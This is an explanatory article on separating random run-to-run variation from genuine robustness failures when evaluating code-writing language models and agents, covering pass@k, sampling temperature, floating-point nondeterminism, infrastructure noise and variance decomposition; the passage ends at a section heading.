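# Telling random variation from real robustness failures when language models write code

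## Pass rates, repeated runs and perturbed prompts

Researchers usually measure how well large language models write programs from written instructions by running the programs against tests. To evaluate robustness, they also change the instructions in a way that should make no difference, such as adding a typo or renaming a variable, and check whether the model solves fewer problems. If it does, they tend to conclude that the change caused the drop.

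That conclusion can be wrong, because the same model often writes a different program each time it receives the same instructions. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving a certain problem, and suppose a typo in the instructions has no effect at all on that chance. Run the model once on each version. The probability that it passes with the original wording and fails with the typo is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. Anyone who looked only at those two outcomes would see a robustness failure about one time in five, although the typo did nothing. (In another 21% of cases the original fails and the version with the typo passes, and the typo would seem to have helped.)

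### Scoring a program by running it

Much of the current practice goes back to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each prompt contains the first line of a function and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest. A program counts as correct if it passes the problem's unit tests, automatic checks that feed the function an input and compare its output with the right answer. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average. Evaluators had often scored generated code by its textual similarity to a reference solution, but Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often got higher similarity scores than right ones.

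The same kind of scoring works for agents, which are systems in which a model issues commands and reads the results over many steps. In SWE-Bench-Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks, the agent has to fix a reported bug in a real software project, and automated tests decide whether it succeeded. A *run* is one generated program or one agent attempt, and it either passes or fails. The *pass rate* is the share of runs that pass, averaged over all the problems in a benchmark.

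### Sampling, temperature and the success probability

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software around the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. How random the draw is depends on a setting, the temperature T. The software divides each score by T, as *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes, and then applies the softmax function, so that a token i with score z_i has the probability

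P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 1. The software picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at a temperature of T = 1, 62% at T = 2, and more than 99% at T = 0.2. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so a single unlikely draw can change the rest of the program. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that two completions of one prompt may differ only in a variable name or may use entirely different algorithms.

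At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so in theory the output is the same every time, though in practice it often isn't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce noise unless temperature 0 is what one wants to study, because the setting can also change the score. His example is a set of true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so the expected score is 2/3. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so every question with a chance above 1/2 becomes a certain pass, and the score rises to 3/4 although the model itself has not changed.

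Real agents can show a larger change in the opposite direction. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified. The agent built on DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks on average at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Evaluators cannot always set the temperature, however. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature a user sends, and a developer quoted in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* got an error from GPT-5 nano for any value other than the default of 1.

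A model's performance on a problem is naturally described by its *success probability*, p, which is the chance that the model, with a given prompt and set-up, passes the problem on one run. This probability varies widely between problems. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which their 12-billion-parameter model, Codex, had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Nobody can observe p directly, because a single run yields only a pass or a fail. A pass is expected when p = 0.9 but is also quite possible when p = 0.17.

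### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three summary measures build on the success probability. *pass@1* is the chance that a single run passes, averaged over the problems, and the pass rate estimates it. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs passes. It suits a programmer who can generate several candidates and keep one that works. *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs pass. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, which are of little use if they get a refund right one day and wrong the next. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

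For one problem with success probability p, and runs that do not influence each other, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Since p is unknown, evaluators run the problem m times, count the c runs that pass, and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, or zero if b is larger than a, and k is at most m. They then average over problems. The pass@k estimator is due to Chen and colleagues, who used 200 runs per problem; the one for pass^k comes from Yao and colleagues.

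Both formulas count groups of k runs. Suppose seven of ten runs pass and k is 2. Ten runs make 45 pairs. In 3 of those pairs both runs fail, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/45, or 0.93. In 21 pairs both runs pass, so the estimate of pass^2 is 21/45, or 0.47.

Chen and colleagues show that replacing p with the observed share c/m gives a biased estimate of pass@k. With a true p of 0.7, pass@2 is 0.91, but with ten runs this shortcut gives 0.889 on average. It is too low because it allows the same run to be picked twice, so a failed run paired with itself counts as two failures. The counting formula averages exactly 0.91, but it assumes that the runs are interchangeable. For agents, this means that an earlier attempt must leave nothing behind that helps or hinders a later one, a condition that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) spells out. When 200 runs per problem are impractical,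 newer methods can pool information across problems. With 5 runs per task, the model in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) closely tracks an 80-run reference.

The gap between the two measures reflects how much the outcome depends on luck. For k = 2, it is exactly the chance that two runs of the same prompt disagree. With p = 0.7, that is 0.91 − 0.49 = 0.42, the sum of the two 21% cases in the typo example. Together, the measures also show how much success rates vary between tasks, which pass@1 alone does not. DeepSWE-preview, in another of the set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had the same success probability of 0.344, pass@5 would be about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time, fails others nearly every time, and is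 erratic on the rest.

### Perturbations and robustness deficits

A *perturbation* is a change to a prompt, or to code inside it, that should leave the correct answer unchanged. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) defines robustness in code generation accordingly, as the ability to keep producing correct and consistent behaviour when inputs differ in form but mean the same. The following pair, slightly shortened, comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, a robustness benchmark for code models. The original prompt is

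```
def remove_lowercase(str1):
    """Remove lowercase substrings from a given string.
    >>> remove_lowercase("PYTHon")
    ('PYTH')
    """
```

and the perturbed prompt changes only the style of the function's name:

```
def removeLowercase(str1):
    """Remove lowercase substrings from a given string.
    >>> removeLowercase("PYTHon")
    ('PYTH')
    """
```

CodeGen-16B-mono solved the first version. For the second, it incorrectly wrote a function that converts the whole string to lowercase. But one completion per prompt is not enough to tell whether the new name lowered the model's chance of success, or by how much.

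A *robustness deficit* is a real fall in success probability caused by a perturbation. If p is the success probability under the original prompt and q is the success probability under the perturbed prompt, there is a deficit of p − q when q is smaller than p. Some deficits are large enough to notice without a statistical test. In *Brittlebench* (2026), word-level changes to HumanEval prompts brought some models close to total failure, because the models copied the garbled words into their code and the code would no longer run. Falls of a few percentage points are hard to tell from ordinary variation.

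In an invented benchmark of 200 problems, a model's success probability is 0.9 on 100 problems, 0.7 on 50 and 0.3 on the other 50, so its expected pass rate is 70%. If a perturbation does not change these probabilities and each prompt is run once, on average 30 problems will pass in the original version and fail in the perturbed one, and another 30 will go from fail to pass. A table of only the first 30 would look like strong evidence of fragility. A real deficit shows up as an imbalance between the two counts. If a perturbation lowers the success probability on a problem from 0.7 to 0.5, the chance of a pass followed by a fail is 0.35 and the chance of the reverse is 0.15. The difference of 0.20 equals the drop in success probability.

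### Standard errors, p-values and two different questions

We need two standard tools to decide whether an imbalance is larger than chance would produce. The *standard error* of a pass rate is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true rate. For n problems with one run each and a measured rate s, Miller gives it as √(s(1 − s)/n). A 70% pass rate on 200 problems therefore has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, which here is from about 64% to 76%. Over many repetitions, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true rate.

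A *p-value* (unrelated to the success probability p) is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the perturbation had no effect and every other assumption in the calculation held. On the invented benchmark, with one run per prompt, a four-point fall has a p-value of roughly 0.3, so a perturbation with no effect would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in about three comparisons out of ten. This does not mean there is a 30% probability that chance alone produced the fall. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists that interpretation among the common misreadings. The calculation assumes that chance alone is at work, so it cannot also give the probability that this assumption is true.

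Neither tool gives a definite answer until we decide what counts as repeating the experiment. It could mean running the same 200 problems again, which fits the *fixed-benchmark question* of whether the pass rate really fell on these particular problems. Or it could mean collecting 200 other problems of the same kind, which fits the *new-problems question* of whether the pass rate would fall on those as well. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy", and warns that two models can differ significantly on the first without differing significantly on the second.

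If the problems in the invented benchmark stay fixed, only random variation between runs matters, and the standard error of the 70% is 2.7 points (the average of p(1 − p) is 0.15, and the square root of 0.15/200 is 0.027). Miller's formula gives 3.2 points because it also includes random variation in which problems were selected. The usual formula therefore gives error bars that are too wide for a fixed benchmark, as NIST notes.

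Most evaluators want to know how a model will do on new problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) argues that measuring the variation between runs is enough by itself only when the specific questions are what matter, as with a driving test whose questions are public or an important unsolved problem. In Wang's counterexample, two models give the same answers on every run, and model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while model B gets 52. B is certainly better on those 100 questions, but the number right would typically shift by about 5 with a different set of 100, so a lead of 2 is poor evidence that B is the better model. A company checking whether a new prompt template breaks its own fixed list of tasks is asking only about those tasks, whereas a paper that calls a model fragile to typos is making a claim about new problems, whether or not its error bars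 account for the choice of problems.

The original and perturbed prompts use the same problems, and a hard problem is hard in both versions, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out of the comparison. But a perturbation may hurt some problems far more than others. Suppose a renamed function cuts the success probability from 0.9 to 0.1 on 10 of the 200 invented problems and leaves the other 190 unchanged. The pass rate on this benchmark falls by four points, and enough runs would establish that. If 5% of all such problems are vulnerable, though, another set of 200 might easily contain 7 or 13 of them, and the fall would then be 2.8 or 5.2 points. More runs on the original 200 problems would not narrow that range.

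## Where run-to-run variation comes from

Extra runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs of the same prompt. But averaging them gives a fair comparison of the original and perturbed prompts only if the causes of that variation affect both equally. The random choice of tokens does, but a server upgrade between the original runs and the perturbed runs affects only the latter, and an evaluator who misses it may report a robustness deficit that the perturbation did not cause. It therefore helps to identify the causes of variation before measuring its size.

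### Token sampling

The random draw of tokens changes what a program does as well as how it looks. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent ChatGPT 829 programming problems five times each at temperature 1 and ran the resulting programs on the same tests. On 47.56% of the HumanEval problems, the five programs did not all give the same output on any test. The figure was 51.00% for APPS and 75.76% for CodeContests, two collections with longer problem descriptions. On 39.63% of the HumanEval problems, one of the five programs passed every test while another passed none. Of the 76 papers on code generation that they read, only 21.1% had considered this variation.

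Those ChatGPT models are long out of date, but newer models vary too. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and modify 32 web applications, repeated its full evaluation three times for several closed models. Claude Fable 5 varied least, with a standard deviation of 0.004 in its overall grade. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each had a standard deviation of about 0.025, which is 25 times the gap between their grades in the main results. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but that gap is clearly too small to show which model is better.

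A stable total can hide a lot of change underneath. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of an agent built on the model GLM-5.1 gave a quality index with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of just 0.94. Yet of the 32 scenarios behind the index, the agent completed 15 every time, failed one every time and was inconsistent on the other 16. (These agent figures reflect every source of variation at once, since nobody held the others fixed.)

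Sampling software takes its random numbers from a generator that can start from a chosen value, called a seed. Reusing the seed with the same prompt should in principle reproduce the output. But it does little to control random variation in a robustness test, because once the original and perturbed prompts have led to different tokens, the software is applying the same random numbers to different texts.

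### Rounding errors and batch size

Ouyang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's programs differed from one request to the next even at temperature 0, though less than at temperature 1. Rounding explains much of the variation at temperature 0.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds the fours to 1230 one at a time, each step gives 1234, which rounds back to 1230. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1238, which rounds to 1240. A language model computes each token's score from a great many such sums. Many servers do this in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, compared with about seven for the 32-bit format FP32.

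The resulting differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model reached the same point in the same answer on two different set-ups. On one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. On the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature 0, the model therefore continued with "know" on the first set-up and "have" on the second.

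According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the order of additions changes from one run to the next mainly because batch size changes. A server handles requests from many users together, in batches, and its routines split up their sums differently for small batches and large ones. A user's result therefore depends on how busy the server is. Yuan and colleagues had pointed instead to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU, the processor that does the arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab quoted that explanation and disputed it. If thread timing were responsible, repeating one matrix multiplication on a GPU should give varying results, but 1,000 repetitions agree to the last bit.

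Other work supports this account. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) confirmed in separate experiments that the routines give identical results on identical inputs, but that frameworks run them differently depending on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about the widely used serving program SGLang, also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of variation. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues fit too, because they deliberately varied the batch size and hardware instead of repeating one unchanged set-up.

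Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". At 1,000 tokens each, the answers comprised 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

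Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects scores. They ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Three of their benchmarks were sets of LiveCodeBench coding problems, grouped by difficulty. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers.

| LiveCodeBench problems | Format | Standard deviation of accuracy across set-ups | Problems whose output text differed | Average token of first difference |
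|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | BF16 | 1.67 points | 100% | 35 |
| Easy | FP32 | 0.37 points | 11% | 1,144 |
| Medium | BF16 | 2.28 points | 100% | 44 |
| Medium | FP32 | 0.44 points | 20% | 2,292 |
| Hard | BF16 | 1.19 points | 100% | 44 |
| Hard | FP32 | 0.42 points | 24% | 5,808 |

In BF16, the text changed on every problem, but accuracy changed by only one or two points. Most wording changes don't affect whether the program is correct, and the effects of those that do partly cancel out over a whole benchmark. On AIME'24, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. AIME'24 has only 30 mathematics problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points.

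People who run a model on their own machines can apply several fixes that aren't available to those who use one through a company's servers. Computing everything in FP32 makes results nearly repeatable, but according to Yuan and colleagues it takes twice the memory and time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the routines so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new routines, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the new routines increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS has adopted the same approach in SGLang.

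Evaluators who sample at a temperature above 0 need them less. Rounding then slightly changes the probabilities of outcomes that are already random, and averaging over runs reduces the variation from both sources. When Yuan and colleagues sampled from the same DeepSeek model on AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of its average score across set-ups was 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points with 64. With 64 runs, FP32 showed a larger spread of 0.7 points. Sampling alone can produce a spread of that size on 30 problems, so there is little sign that rounding still mattered.

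### How one changed token redirects an agent

Many token changes are harmless in short programs, but they affect agents more because a different word can lead to a different command, which returns different information for every later step. Bjarnason and colleagues describe an example from Django, a Python web framework, where the task was to change the Paginator class so that a program could loop over its pages directly. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class and the other with a plan to check the Django source code.

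The first run then searched a single file. It found the right file but failed because it inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax. The second run searched the whole directory, read more of the code, found the correct place and passed. The first plan contained no mistakes, but its wording led to a narrower search.

This example comes from the largest study of the problem so far. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models, each with two scaffolds (the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results). They tested every pairing at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0, which made 12 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark that has since lost favour, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

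Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A gain of two or three points from a single run with a new prompt could therefore easily be random variation. The ranges stayed wide at temperature 0, where Qwen3-32B with one scaffold scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. The standard deviation was larger at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature in four of the six pairings, and the same in the other two. Ten runs are too few to show that any particular increase was real, but the results do not support the idea that temperature 0 makes agents more consistent.

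Runs split early, which helps to explain this. For the agent that combined DeepSWE-preview with a simple scaffold called nano-agent, two runs at temperature 1.0 typically first differed at token 5. At temperature 0, the median was token 56. That is still close to the start of a record of roughly a thousand tokens or more, so nearly all the agent's decisions come after the split. The study let both rounding and the computers on which the agents worked vary, so its results can't show how much each contributed to the variation at temperature 0.

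### Changes to the model or the server

On a hosted service, the model itself may also change. Providers often offer a model under a general name and can later switch that name to a newer version, so the same request may reach a different model a month later. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against this by requesting dated versions, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0125.

Even when a model's name includes a date, the provider can still move the model to other hardware, use a different numerical format or change how the server groups requests. Experiments by Yuan and colleagues show that such changes can alter outputs even when the weights are identical. Users usually cannot see these changes, but they can rerun some original prompts at the start and end of an experiment and compare the results.

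*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, reports two sessions in which its unmodified baseline agent attempted 128 tasks four times each. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 in the second, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. Ordinary variation between runs gives such a difference a standard deviation of 1.44 points, so there was no sign that anything had changed. However, this check would probably not have detected a real shift of two points.

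### The test environment

A run's outcome also depends on the machine that executes the code. Time limits are common, and a program that finishes within the limit on an idle machine can exceed it on a busy one. Ouyang and colleagues allowed three seconds for each problem, so a program that normally needs 2.9 seconds could fail this way. They ran their tests one after another to keep them from interfering with each other. Some tests are also *flaky*, meaning they can pass or fail on the same code. An evaluator can find flaky tests by saving a generated program and testing it several times, which requires no further calls to the model.

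Agents depend on their surroundings much more, since they install software, start servers and wait for replies. In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) happened to measure the resulting variation well. The WatchPoint system inspects a web application after a coding agent's first attempt has failed and gives the agent feedback for a second attempt. Because it cannot influence first attempts, those made with WatchPoint switched on and those made with it switched off were two repetitions of the same experiment, with the same model, MiniMax M2.7, at temperature 0.

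Between the two repetitions with MiniMax M2.7, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) *flipped*, meaning they changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. With a second model, GLM-5, 104 of 820 tasks flipped. Most of the flips cancelled out, so the overall scores changed far less. MiniMax M2.7 passed 18.0% of tasks on the first attempt in one repetition and 16.4% in the other.

In their logs, Yang and colleagues found several ways in which the environment had sent agents down different paths:

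- An agent sometimes contacted a web server before it had finished starting, received an error and set about fixing a fault that did not exist.
- Commands had a limit of 60 seconds, and a slow network could push a step past it in one run but not in another.
- Lists of files came back in different orders, so agents began by editing different files.

Yang and colleagues' evidence is not enough to show, as they conclude, that the variation came from the agents' use of tools and not from the model. They accessed both models through hosted services, where rounding can change the output even at temperature 0, and the logs do not show how many flips each cause produced.

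The benchmark's design also made flips more common. Each project is a sequence of 20 tasks, and an agent that fails a task twice cannot attempt the rest, which then count as failures. In one project, seven tasks that the agent passed in the first repetition counted as failures in the second, and none changed in the other direction. Those seven flips may well have resulted from a single early difference. Any calculation that treats them as independent will underestimate how much the total can vary.

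Limits on memory and processing power can shift a score in one direction, which is worse for a comparison than random flips. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing cluster. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any task that exceeded this amount even for a moment, while the leaderboard used a more lenient system.

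Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with six levels of resources, from the strict ceiling to no ceiling at all. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks at the strict ceiling to 2.1% when the ceiling was three times as high, and to 0.5% with no ceiling. The success rate did not change detectably up to three times the recommended resources (p = 0.40), because most of the agents that the system shut down were not on track to solve the task anyway. Between that level and no ceiling, the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points, although infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no ceiling than with the strict one (p < 0.01).

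The later gains came from solutions that work only with plenty of memory. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models first install a large set of standard Python packages. Under a tight memory limit, the installation runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected. A memory limit can therefore determine which strategies succeed, in addition to causing random crashes. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten runs each, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

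Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy. Anthropic did not measure the size of this effect.

The company advised guaranteeing each task a certain amount of memory and setting a higher limit at which the system stops the task. An evaluator should choose the gap between the two so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. This comparison is meaningful only with enough runs, because in a small experiment almost no two settings will differ significantly.

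Terminal-Bench followed the method for version 4.0. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, ran the calibration. The team gave the tasks far more resources than they needed, then looked for reasonable settings that left the final scores unchanged. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. The team also repaired 19 tasks, some because of flaky behaviour. Version 4.0 produces fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the maximum length. However, Claude Sonnet 5, which used more than three times as many tokens as Opus 5, still ran out of time on some tasks.

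### Which causes averaging removes

Whether averaging helps depends on how a cause falls on the two sets of runs. On the invented benchmark of 200 problems, suppose that random crashes destroy 5% of all runs, regardless of the prompt and of whether the run would have passed. The expected pass rate drops from 70% to 66.5% for both prompts. If p and q are again the success probabilities under the original and perturbed prompts and e is the chance of a crash, the measured difference is

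p(1 − e) − q(1 − e) = (1 − e)(p − q).

A perturbation with no effect still shows an average difference of zero, and a true deficit of 10 points appears as 9.5. The crashes add some noise, which shrinks as the number of runs grows.

Suppose the evaluator completes all the original runs on Monday and all the perturbed runs on Tuesday, and the crashes happen only on Tuesday. The perturbed prompts will appear to lower the pass rate by 3.5 points even though the perturbation had no effect. Running more of them on Tuesday won't correct the error, and extra runs can even make a wrong conclusion more likely. If a change on the server lowers the second day's pass rate by four points, one run per prompt gives a p-value of about 0.3, and a careful evaluator would draw no conclusion. With 20 runs per prompt, the standard error of the difference for this fixed benchmark falls from 3.9 points to about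 0.9. The same four-point gap then has a p-value below 0.00001, although the server change caused it and the perturbation did not.

| Cause | When averaging removes it | When it biases the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Both prompts use the same sampling settings | The temperature or another setting differs |
| Rounding | Both prompts meet the same mixture of batch sizes and hardware | One prompt runs on other hardware or under a different load |
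| Model or server changes | Not through extra runs alone | The change falls between the original and perturbed runs |
| Crashes, timeouts and memory limits | They strike both prompts equally often | Limits differ, or one prompt leads to longer or heavier runs |
| Flaky tests | They fail equally often for both prompts | One prompt leads to programs that trigger them more often |

### Designing the comparison

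The simplest precaution is to keep everything possible the same across both sets of runs, including the dated model version, sampling settings, scaffold, time and memory limits, type of hardware, benchmark version, and number of jobs running in parallel. The number of parallel jobs matters because it affects both the batch size on a private server and the load on the machine that runs the tests. Terminal-Bench now numbers its releases to show what evaluators must redo after a change. A new first number means they must rerun the agents, a new second number means they need only regrade the old attempts, and a new third number means the old results still stand.

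The evaluator can deal with changes outside their control by interleaving the original and perturbed runs in time. *Contain, Conform, Compare* did this for its agents by running the baseline in the same job queue as the modified versions. For a robustness test on the invented benchmark with ten runs per prompt, the evaluator would shuffle all 4,000 runs into one list. A slow hour or an unannounced update then affects about as many original runs as perturbed ones, and a shift that is the same for both largely cancels out of the difference.

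Running the original and perturbed prompts in random order is better than running each original immediately before its perturbed version. LMSYS notes that SGLang's outputs at temperature 0 also depend on its cache, which stores work already done on the opening part of a prompt. If the original always runs first, the opening of the perturbed version will more often be in the cache already. A random order prevents this systematic difference. Anthropic recommends running evaluations at several times and on several days. An evaluator can do both by dividing the work into daily blocks, each with equal numbers of original and perturbed runs of every problem, and shuffling the order within each block.

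Interleaving does not help when the perturbation changes how much time or memory a run needs. For example, a garbled instruction might make an agent explore more files and therefore run out of time more often. The fall in success probability is real under that time limit, but it could vanish under a longer one. An evaluator can recognise this only by recording errors such as timeouts separately from ordinary failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording the task and outcome of every attempt. Robustness tests should also record the prompt version, the starting time, the model version and the reason the run ended, such as a failed test, a timeout, a lack of memory or a lost connection. If timeouts are equally common under both prompts, they are unlikely to explain the drop.

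Evaluators should not discard every run that ended in an error, because the agent causes some errors itself. A lost connection is unrelated to the agent's program, but running out of memory after installing needless packages may result from how the agent chose to work. Evaluators should decide which errors justify a repeat before seeing any results, and apply the same rule to both prompts. Repeating only the suspicious failures on the original prompt would raise its pass rate and make the agent appear less robust than it is.

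## Estimating the noise by rerunning the original prompt

Running every original prompt several times measures both the pass rate and how much the outcomes vary when nothing has changed. Any later drop is evidence of a robustness failure only if it is large relative to that variation. Estimating the variation need not require extra runs, because the same runs can serve as the original half of the comparison if the evaluator interleaves them with the perturbed ones.

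For N problems and K runs per problem, the evaluator fills in a table with one row per problem and one column per run, entering 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Keeping the whole table matters because the average alone does not show whether the failures come from a few problems the model never solves or from erratic results on many.

In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions. Penguins in a Table has word problems about small tables of data, and Formal Fallacies has questions about whether arguments are valid. Despite the similar averages, the models were more consistent on each individual Penguins question than on each Formal Fallacies question, but their performance differed more from one Penguins question to another.

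Every run has to be a fresh request. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model would look almost perfectly consistent if the provider answered a repeated request with a stored response.

### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. For one problem with success probability p, the variance between runs is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p = 0.5, 0.09 when p = 0.9, and zero when the model always passes or always fails. The average of p(1 − p) over all problems is the *within-problem variance*, and the variance of p across problems is the *between-problem variance*.

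These two add up to the total variance of a single outcome. Let μ be the average success probability. If we pick a problem at random and run it once, it passes with probability μ, so the total variance is μ(1 − μ). The within-problem variance equals μ minus the average of p², and the between-problem variance equals the average of p² minus μ². When we add them, the p² terms cancel:

within + between = μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ) = total.

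So the total depends only on the pass rate. At 70%, it is 0.21 for any model on any benchmark, and only the split still has to be measured.

The same two parts have several names. Wang calls the within-problem part prediction noise, the between-problem part data noise, and their sum total noise. Zhou and colleagues call the within-problem part "aleatoric" and the between-problem part "epistemic". Miller applied this basic split to language-model evaluations in 2024. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses a general form of the split called generalizability theory, which dates from the early 1970s.

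The split matters because averaging affects the two parts differently. Averaging K runs of a problem divides the within-problem variance by K but leaves the problem as hard as it was. Averaging over N problems then divides everything by N. The variance of a pass rate, for the new-problems question, is therefore

(between + within/K) / N.

For the fixed-benchmark question, the problems do not change, so the between-problem term drops out and leaves within/(NK). More runs can make this as small as one likes, but they cannot bring the first quantity below between/N.

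### Estimating both parts from the table

Nobody observes p, so the evaluator works with p̂, the share of a problem's K runs that passed. The estimates are

within ≈ average over problems of K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)

between ≈ sample variance of p̂ − within/K,

where the sample variance is the sum of squared distances from the mean divided by N − 1. Four problems with five runs each are far too few for a real evaluation, but they are enough to show the arithmetic:

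| Problem | Passes out of 5 | p̂ | p̂(1 − p̂) | 5/4 × p̂(1 − p̂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| C | 2 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.75 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.125 |

The within-problem variance is 0.125. The four values of p̂ differ from their mean of 0.55 by 0.45, 0.25, −0.15 and −0.55. The squares of these differences add up to 0.59, and dividing by 3 gives a sample variance of 0.197. Subtracting 0.125/5, or 0.025, leaves a between-problem variance of about 0.172.

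In Python, with the passes and fails in an N-by-K array A, the whole calculation takes three lines:

```
p = A.mean(axis=1)
within = (K / (K - 1) * p * (1 - p)).mean()
between = p.var(ddof=1) - within / K
```

(Wang's version divides by N instead of N − 1. On 200 problems this changes the sample variance by half a percent.)

The between-problem estimate can be negative. If four problems pass 3, 3, 2 and 2 times out of 5, the sample variance of p̂ is 0.013, but variation between runs alone would produce about 0.06 even if all four problems were equally hard. Subtracting gives −0.047. Because a variance can't be negative, the convention is to replace the estimate with zero, as *CyclicJudge* (2026) does in an analysis of AI-graded answers. The problems may still differ in difficulty when the estimate is set to zero, but the data don't show it. Negative estimates should be rare on benchmarks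 of reasonable size. Zhou and colleagues never got one from their 99 problems, and in random subsets of 30 problems the estimate was zero or negative only 0.6% of the time.

The first formula divides by zero when K = 1, because one run per problem gives no information about how a second would have differed. Hardy and colleagues had this problem with data from public agent leaderboards, which seldom repeat a task with the same model and scaffold. They could not separate variation between runs from differences in how well each combination of model and scaffold suits each task.

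### Why the correction for few runs matters

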